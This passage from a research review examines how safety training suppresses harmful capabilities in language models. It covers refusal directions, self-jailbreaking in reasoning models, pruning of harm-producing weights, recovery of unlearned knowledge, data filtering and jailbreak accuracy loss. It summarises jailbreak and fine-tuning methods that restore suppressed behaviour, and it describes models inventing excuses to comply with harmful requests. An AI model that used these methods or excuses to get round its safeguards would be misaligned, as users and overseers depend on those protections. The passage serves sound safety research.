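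It is less certain that the recovered mechanisms are the original ones. Li and colleagues note that the R1-distilled models did not start from safety-trained models. The distilled models may have learned to refuse from their teacher's examples. OpenThinker-7B is a clearer case because it started from the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the prompting and pruning experiments did not include it. The team also did not measure how much training a model that had never learned to refuse would need to start refusing, the comparison that would distinguish suppression from removal.

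Yong and Bach (2025) provide better evidence on that point in *Self-Jailbreaking*, because they studied models that were safe before their reasoning training. After training on harmless mathematics, science or code, models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters answered 60% to 95% of harmful requests, up from under 5%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low (2 on a five-point scale). When asked, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

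The reasoning often contained an excuse the user had not offered, such as that the user might be testing a shop's security. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the successful cases. They had s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 reasoning problems, rewrite such sentences without the excuse. The original sentences lowered an internal measure of perceived harm by 2.9 on average, while the rewritten ones left it almost unchanged. Steering the model back towards perceiving harm restored many refusals. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data produced refusal rates above 95%.

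### Whether reasoning makes refusal sturdier

Reasoning makes refusal harder to remove with a single edit. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from their four models, harmful compliance rose less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. Arditi and colleagues' removals had barely affected such scores. But much of the resistance in the steering study came from holding the original reasoning fixed, which an attacker who can edit activations has no reason to do. When the model could rewrite its reasoning, steering succeeded on 94% of requests.

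Reasoning often makes models less safe when they face ordinary harmful requests. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 14.1% | 7.4% |

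The increase was largest in the 32-billion-parameter model, so size did not prevent it. In Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues found attention heads that support refusal by attending to the empty space where the reasoning would have been. When the model did reason, its internal signals for refusing and complying overlapped within the reasoning. Longer reasoning may also make refusal less likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that it shifts some heads' attention away from the harmful request, and that switching those heads off weakens the refusal signal.

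These comparisons cover only harmful requests, so they can't show whether reasoning makes a model worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer everything. Ri and colleagues also tested harmless requests. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant overall, but made GPT-OSS-20B more inclined to refuse. None of the four improved on both kinds of request.

The difference probably has more to do with training than with reasoning itself, though GPT-OSS-20B is also the largest of the four. Struppek and colleagues' tests of much larger models also suggest that training matters more. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next (80 billion parameters) was unusually resistant to prefilling, but DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion), which also reasons, was not.

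Safety training can also make a model's answers safe without making its reasoning look safe. In Yong and Bach's safety-trained version of s1.1-7B, about 37% of the safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse for helping.

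## The parameters that produce harmful answers

Refusal only determines whether a model answers a harmful request. To generate the answer, the model may use some weights that it hardly needs for other text. Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for such weights by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The earlier search for sparse safety weights in Llama-2-chat had used a similar method to find what a model needs to refuse.

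### Choosing which weights to remove

The researchers first disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then scored every weight w as the earlier search had, but kept the sign of the score:

s = w · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the negative log-probability of those harmful answers. Setting w to zero changes L by about −s. If s is negative, removing the weight raises L, which makes the harmful answers less likely. If s is positive, the weight was working against those answers, and removing it makes them more likely.

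They also scored each weight on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign because a weight with a large effect in either direction may matter for ordinary work. They kept the weights with the highest ordinary scores and, from the rest, removed those that contributed most to harmful answers. An invented example with three weights shows how this works.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Harmful score | Ordinary score | Decision |
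|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.01 | Remove |
| B | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 0.02 | Keep, because it opposes harmful answers |
| C | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 0.50 | Keep, because ordinary answers need it |

Without the sign, A and B would look equally important, although removing B would make the model more harmful.

The score assumes the loss is linear and ignores interactions between weights, so it can't predict the effect of removing thousands of weights at once. The team therefore tested different amounts of pruning. They judged answers with StrongREJECT, an automated classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 to a fully compliant harmful one. Among the versions that scored below 0.1 on a separate set of requests, they kept the one that answered the most trivia questions correctly.

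The final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is 80,000 weights. The search for safety weights had removed up to 3% of the network.

### How far harmful answers fell

The main tests used requests from a different dataset, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. The table shows average harm scores before and after pruning. A dash marks an attack that did not work on the original model.

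| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Translation with role play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

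Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, of similar size and from the same parts of the network, changed almost nothing, so it matters which weights are removed.

Pruning worked better against some attacks than others. When the prompt contained 16 examples of compliance, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, so pruning gave no protection. The hardest test disabled refusal and prefilled a harmful opening. In that test, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The pruned models had become worse at writing harmful answers but could still write some.

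Pruning slightly reduced general ability. Accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. The side effects were much larger on harmless questions close to topics that models learn to refuse. The pruned Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary requests for financial advice, up from 2.3%. Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused them, but it began 73% of its answers with an apology before helping.

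### Shared between harms, separate from facts

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights. They selected weights using requests from one category, excluding any that also belonged to a second, then pruned those weights and tested the model on the second category. It gave fewer harmful answers in that category too. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with the weights that matter for trivia.

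As a control, the team tested whether this method could separate almost any ability from the rest of the model. They targeted factual knowledge, selecting the weights that contributed most to correct trivia answers. This time they found no clean separation. In all three models, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy.

The control shows that the method cannot isolate every ability. But factual recall is a very broad ability, and harmful answers depend on it. Another narrow behaviour, such as writing legal contracts, would be a closer comparison. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may also be separable.

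Ponkshe and colleagues did not find a separate safety subspace, but they studied the changes that training makes, including those that also serve other tasks. Their result therefore doesn't contradict this separation of harmful answers.

The team applied the same method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Pruning a sparse set of weights before the fine-tuning reduced the bad behaviour on unrelated questions, although the model learned the narrow behaviour just as well. The weights for harmful answers were mostly the wrong ones to remove for this purpose, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to have largely different mechanisms.

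### Producing harm and understanding it

A model that can no longer write instructions for a crime might also have lost its understanding of why the crime is harmful. To test this, Orgad and colleagues asked pruned models whether requests were harmful and, if so, why.

The pruned models often refused even these tasks. When asked to explain the harm in a request, Llama refused half the time before pruning and every time afterwards, while Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 99%. The researchers therefore prefilled the first few words of each answer, both before and after pruning, to see what the models could do once they had started answering.

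| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Pruning removed almost all of the ability to write harmful answers but left most of the ability to recognise and explain harm. Orgad and colleagues describe the losses in understanding as minimal, which understates them. The pruned Llama was more likely than the original to call harmless requests harmful, and it did so for almost a third of them.

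Pruning the weights that support refusal made the models refuse far less and give harmful answers more readily. It also made them worse at explaining why requests are harmful. For example, after the more destructive of two such prunings, Qwen2.5-14B said that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. Refusal therefore seems to share some mechanisms with reasoning about harm, even though the sets of weights selected for the different abilities hardly overlapped.

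To further test what pruning had removed, the team fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, far too few to teach the subject matter of all the test requests. Harm scores rose again, so the models must have kept much of the underlying knowledge. In this respect pruning differs from unlearning, which is meant to erase the knowledge itself.

The recovery was only partial, and the automatic scores overstated it. The retrained original Llama wrote a poem praising a wartime genocide when asked and scored 0.36, but the retrained pruned version scored higher, at 0.47, for a poem condemning the genocide. A second AI judge rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious person. It gave the original models a median of 9 out of 10 after fine-tuning and prefilling. It gave the pruned models low marks much more often, because many of their answers were formatted like harmful instructions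 but had little usable content.

### Where the weights lie

If refusal is like a gate that every request has to pass through, pruning weights in a few consecutive layers should be enough to disable refusal. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning only the selected weights within a continuous range of layers. For refusal, pruning those weights in five to seven consecutive layers, between 11% and 16% of the network, had the same effect as pruning them throughout the model.

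The weights for harmful answers were much more widely spread. In Llama, the researchers had to prune them across half the layers to match the full effect. In the two Qwen models, even that was not enough. This helps explain how a jailbreak can defeat refusal at one point in the network while leaving the model's ability to produce the answer intact.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, locate the cause of harmful answers mainly in the MLPs of the late layers. They studied six Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They patched activations from a nearly identical harmless prompt into the run for each harmful one, then measured how far the predicted next token moved towards the harmless case:

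IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|.

Each P is a set of next-token probabilities, and the bars denote the sum of the differences between two sets. A positive result means the replacement made the prediction more like the harmless one.

This is weak evidence about how models write harmful answers, because it covers only one token, which in a chat model often shows whether the model is about to refuse. The results for whole layers are also puzzling. Ganguli and Moraffah report effects near zero in the middle layers and negative effects in the last one, but replacing every token's residual stream at any layer should make all later computation identical to the harmless run and so produce the largest possible effect. Their intervention therefore probably differed from their description of it. Orgad and colleagues' finding that the weights are spread out is more convincing,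 because they judged complete answers.

### When the separation appears

Orgad and colleagues next asked whether safety training creates this separation. They pruned OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of its training, using the checkpoints its developers published. The table shows the largest reduction in harm score they achieved while losing at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia.

| Stage | Attack by prefilling | Refusal disabled as well |
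|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Further training on selected data | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning protected the model against prefilling mainly by raising its refusal rate from 46% to 96%. With refusal disabled, pruning removed much less of the harm. The researchers could not remove most of the harmful answers independently of refusal until the DPO stage.

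The allowance of 10 points is large for a model that answered only 43% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly at these later stages. With an allowance of 5 points, the reductions with refusal disabled were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%. The jump at DPO remains, but reinforcement learning no longer appears to add to it.

The pattern is less consistent across other models. Pruning reduced harm under prefilling by 57.2% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 94.9% in the instruct version. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, it reduced harm by 97.2% even in the base version. That model refused almost half of the requests before pruning, and the researchers suspect that its pretraining data included examples of refusal. Among the instruct versions of Qwen2.5, the results also depended on size. The researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so only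 with a significant loss of general ability at 7 billion, and had the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

It is also unclear which part of the DPO stage made the difference. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers drew the DPO prompts from a general pool, and the later reinforcement learning covered chat, mathematics and code. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports three groups of DPO data: 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs covering longer conversations. Much of this training taught the model to prefer better answers in general, so the separation may not come from safety training. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that something other than DPO could be responsible.

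The separation did not make OLMo's ordinary behaviour safer either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the published 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose during DPO and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On another, it rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% after reinforcement learning.

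Refusal seems to take shape earlier. In the smaller OLMo-2-1B, Labunets found that the refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning already pointed much the same way as in the finished model. To test whether preference training separates harmful answers from other abilities, researchers would need to train one base model in several ways, as Nguyen and colleagues did for refusal circuits, and then prune each version.

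### More than a surface layer

Orgad and colleagues argue that jailbreaks don't prove that safety training is superficial. On their account, refusal is a shallow gate on harmful answers, but training also concentrates what the model needs to produce those answers in a compact set of weights. If so, the wrapper account, in which fine-tuning adds a small change on top of a largely unchanged ability, would describe refusal better than it describes the rest of the network.

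The OLMo results support this only in part. With refusal disabled and a harmful opening prefilled, the unpruned model scored 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after DPO and 0.62 after reinforcement learning. The reorganisation during DPO made the ability to give harmful answers easier for researchers to remove, but it did not reduce that ability in the unpruned model, so someone who gets past refusal can still use it.

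Pruning shows that harmful answers depend on the removed weights, at least for the requests and attacks tested, but not that those weights are enough to produce them. The rest of the network still has to supply grammar, facts and planning. And because the method spares every weight that matters much for ordinary answers, it can't identify the weights that harmful and harmless answers share, which may be most of the weights that harmful answers use.

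Another possible explanation is that the removed weights do something narrower than producing harm, such as keeping the text fluent once the model has begun an answer it would normally refuse. Under attack, some pruned models repeated a single letter or got stuck in a loop instead of giving a weaker version of the harmful answer. Pruning also lowered the coherence of Qwen2.5-14B's prefilled answers to harmful requests from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the coherence of its trivia answers barely changed.

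## Recovering suppressed capabilities and removing them

Training on just 30 harmful examples partly restored the harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues had removed by pruning the model. A model that no longer shows a capability may therefore still have it, and researchers use three kinds of test to check whether it does.

The prompt test makes the same request in other ways, such as in another language, in a different format or with a jailbreak. The intervention test reads or edits the model's activations, or deletes weights, without any training. The retraining test fine-tunes the model until the capability returns, then compares the number of steps this took (S) with the number needed to teach a model that never had the capability (S₀). The ratio S/S₀ is near 0 for a suppressed capability and near 1 for a removed one. Suppose 50 steps restore a model's knowledge of a virus. If a model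 that never learned about the virus needs 5,000 steps, the knowledge was still there. If it needs only 60, the first model recovered quickly because the subject is easy to teach.

If the prompt or intervention test recovers a capability, that capability survived, as long as the researchers didn't supply the answers themselves. A failed test shows much less, because another prompt or intervention might have worked. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore scores each method by the most successful of a varied set of jailbreaks, but the model may still retain more than that jailbreak recovers. Only the retraining test can provide positive evidence of removal.

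Jailbreaks, removing the refusal direction, and fine-tuning can all bring back the harmful answers that refusal training suppresses. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals with six steps of fine-tuning. They didn't compare it with a model that had never learned the material, but six steps are far too few to teach a model chemistry, so it probably already had the knowledge.

### Recovering "unlearned" knowledge

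Most unlearning methods use a "forget" set of texts about the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of texts about everything else. The simplest, gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain,

where each term is the average of −log p over the tokens in that set. The model becomes worse at predicting the first set and stays good at predicting the second. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. Neither objective requires the facts to leave the weights.

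Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its score for continuing passages in the style of the books was 77% below the original model's. Yet it did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books. For easy questions, probes could also read the correct answer from its activations as accurately as from the original's. Training had mostly stopped the model from writing text full of Harry Potter terms. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books brought the continuation score close to the original's, but this is weaker evidence that the model had kept its knowledge, because the sentences could have taught it some of the material again.

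Unlearning and refusal training have similar weaknesses. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared them on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. The unlearning methods were RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model against unwanted answers. The refusal training was DPO with refusals as the preferred answers. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%.

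| Attempt at recovery | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

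Failing to recover a capability with one method is weak evidence that the capability is gone. In a model unlearned with RMU, reading the intermediate layers recovered almost nothing, but removing one direction per layer recovered everything. A few dozen directions can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the answers must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on the ten texts can't have taught the model much either, because they came from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material.

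The evidence for NPO is weaker. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same benchmark, so a recovered score of 45% may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests instead of knowledge of biology. NPO had lowered Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%, and DPO had lowered it to 49.7%, so both methods may have done some real damage to the model. The DPO training was also harsher than ordinary safety training because it used the correct answers as the rejected examples.

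Other studies found similar weaknesses in unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that putting filler text before a question can restore unlearned knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods and reports that either emphasising keywords revives the knowledge or the unlearning damages the model much more widely. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse recent unlearning techniques.

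### Separating recovery from teaching

A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning on the forgotten facts may have recovered them or just learned them again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents an experiment designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

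I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it using facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four-fifths (628 facts) and test it on the remaining 157. Retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, but it can undo a general tendency to hide facts of that kind. If the model can then recall the held-out facts, they were still in its weights after unlearning.

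The main experiments tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the held-out questions. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because some guesses are correct. For example, if the original model had scored 80%, a retrained model recovering 88% of that would score about 70%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the recovered share to about 83%.

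Two further experiments support the method. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and took a model that had never been taught them. After retraining on some of the birthdays, its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, so retraining on some revealed very little about the others. In the second, they used a model in which they knew the facts survived, because they had taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then hidden them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

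Birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, which means little of this knowledge was recovered. After RMU, however, the recovery rate was high even for the birthdays. Many unlearning studies test on invented facts taught through fine-tuning, so they may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

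A low recovery rate doesn't guarantee that a method removed the facts, because it might have hidden each one separately. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Unlearning that holds up better

One possible reason for these failures is that unlearning usually aims to change a model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether perfect outputs would be enough to remove a capability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable.

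When both models were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A toy network whose output is g × k, where k represents stored knowledge and g is a gate, shows how this can happen. A network with k = 5 and g = 0 outputs zero, as does one with k = 0 and g = 1. But the first only has to reopen the gate, while the second has to learn everything that k represents.

Lee and colleagues also trained a new network with random weights to copy the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This kind of distillation seems to transfer a model's visible behavior without its hidden capabilities. The team therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a bilingual model and distilled the result into a new network. The new network resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as well as a model never trained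 on the forgotten material. The same approach worked for unlearning multiplication and division, though less well with the unlearning method RMU, which had damaged the model's addition and subtraction.

Distilling into a new network costs nearly as much as training one. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN.

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α determines how much of the old network the noise replaces. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

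This is the best evidence for removal by unlearning, because it includes the comparison that the retraining test requires. But most of it comes from very small models and subjects that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English. Dangerous and ordinary biology overlap far more. The team reports that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

Two newer methods also use distillation, but their tests are less demanding. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to answer as it would under a prompt that suppresses the unwanted subject. When a model had only the prompt, an instruction to ignore it raised the score on Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unprotected model's 40.0. The distilled model's score stayed low, but this shows resistance only to prompting. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies distillation to models that process images. Retraining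 on a fifth of the forgotten images raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%. That result alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or just slow to return.

### Elasticity

Why does suppressed behaviour return so easily? Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring its largest dataset. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a small amount of new data disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

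|D_pretraining| × ΔKL_pretraining ≈ |D_alignment| × ΔKL_alignment.

|D| is the size of a dataset, and ΔKL is the change in how far the model's predictions diverge from it. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If pretraining used two trillion tokens and safety training used 200 million, new data would disturb the effects of safety training 10,000 times as much.

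The theorem describes a model fitted to all the data together, but real models learn in stages, and the latest stage can have influence far out of proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues had to assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

In their first experiment, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered Llama 2 7B and 13B and Llama 3 8B. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses were also measured on different texts, so the earlier versions' outputs may have been easier to predict.

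In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. In similar tests, the initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. But training on unsafe examples makes a model's answers less safe whether or not the model is elastic, so the initial drop is weak evidence of a return to pretraining.

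Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test, because such data doesn't reward harmful answers. Łucki and colleagues restored most of Zephyr's hazardous knowledge with ten harmless texts, as elasticity would suggest. Deeb and Roger's finding that facts from pretraining returned more readily than facts from fine-tuning also fits elasticity, although RMU's results on the birthdays don't. A simpler explanation for much of this is that safety training and unlearning make small changes that later training can easily disrupt, and the model then does what it did before. This explanation doesn't need the spring law, in which each dataset pulls on the model in proportion to its size. There is good evidence that suppression is fragile, but not that it follows the spring law.

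### Filtering the pretraining data

If a developer removes dangerous material before pretraining, there is nothing to suppress afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, a less strict filter sent flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

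To reduce the effect of tricks such as choosing the longest answer, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change their scores on the threat questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful material.

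A filtered model is close to the comparison model that the retraining test calls for, so these results also give a rough estimate of how much training it takes to teach the subject from nothing. The amount is modest, since 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of those used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

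Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. Filtered models answered questions about a paper well when they were also given its abstract. A model that can search the web could use dangerous material in the same way. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness matters less if the material is easy to find, because a person could then search for it without the model. It can also be useful, since a company could give only trusted users access to a database.

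Filtering also works better against some harms than others. When other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A model can be insulting without any specialised knowledge, and it may need to have seen insults to recognise them. This is a plausible explanation of the conflicting results, but no one has tested it directly.

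The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions and never taught the models to follow instructions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### How good the recovered answers are

A jailbroken model may comply but give a worse answer than it could. Judging instructions for a weapon requires rare expertise, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They used instructions or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

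tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

It counts only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the jailbreak method. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, its accuracy fell to roughly 8%, a relative loss of about 91%. Fine-tuning away the refusals, or filling the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly. Since some methods recovered nearly all of the accuracy, refusal training can't have destroyed the ability. Most of the loss must come from what the attack does to the question or to the model's reasoning.

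Jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in the 405-billion-parameter Llama as in the smaller Llama models, but a stronger model lost much less than a weaker one in tests of newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum reasoning.

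Much of the difference in accuracy loss between weaker and stronger models comes from their ability to decode the question. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encode it, and weaker models often fail to decode it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64. Jailbreaks that don't use codes reduce the stronger models' accuracy very little. The attacks that reduce accuracy least may be those that leave the question unchanged. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adds text designed to mislead the classifiers around a model, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

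Zhu and colleagues measured the loss against the same models' answers without a jailbreak, so their figures show how much a jailbreak worsens the answers, not whether safety training damaged the underlying knowledge. Nikolić and colleagues' experiments address that question more directly. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues reported the best result from ten ways of asking the question, so an attacker who can't check the answers might do worse.

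Performance fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Small mistakes may accumulate over many steps, so multiple-choice scores could overstate how much help a jailbroken model would give with a long project.

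## Mathematical arguments that some jailbreaks will remain

Better training has made jailbreaks harder to find, but it may never eliminate them. Several papers try to prove that it can't, at least while the model keeps the capabilities that safety training suppresses. Whether the proofs apply to real models depends on their assumptions.

### Behaviour expectation bounds

An early argument of this kind, by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour expectation is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They write the model's probability distribution over text as

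P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make α tiny.

A prompt changes these weights, because text that P₋ would be more likely to write is evidence that P₋ is the author. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of P₋ after a prompt s are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

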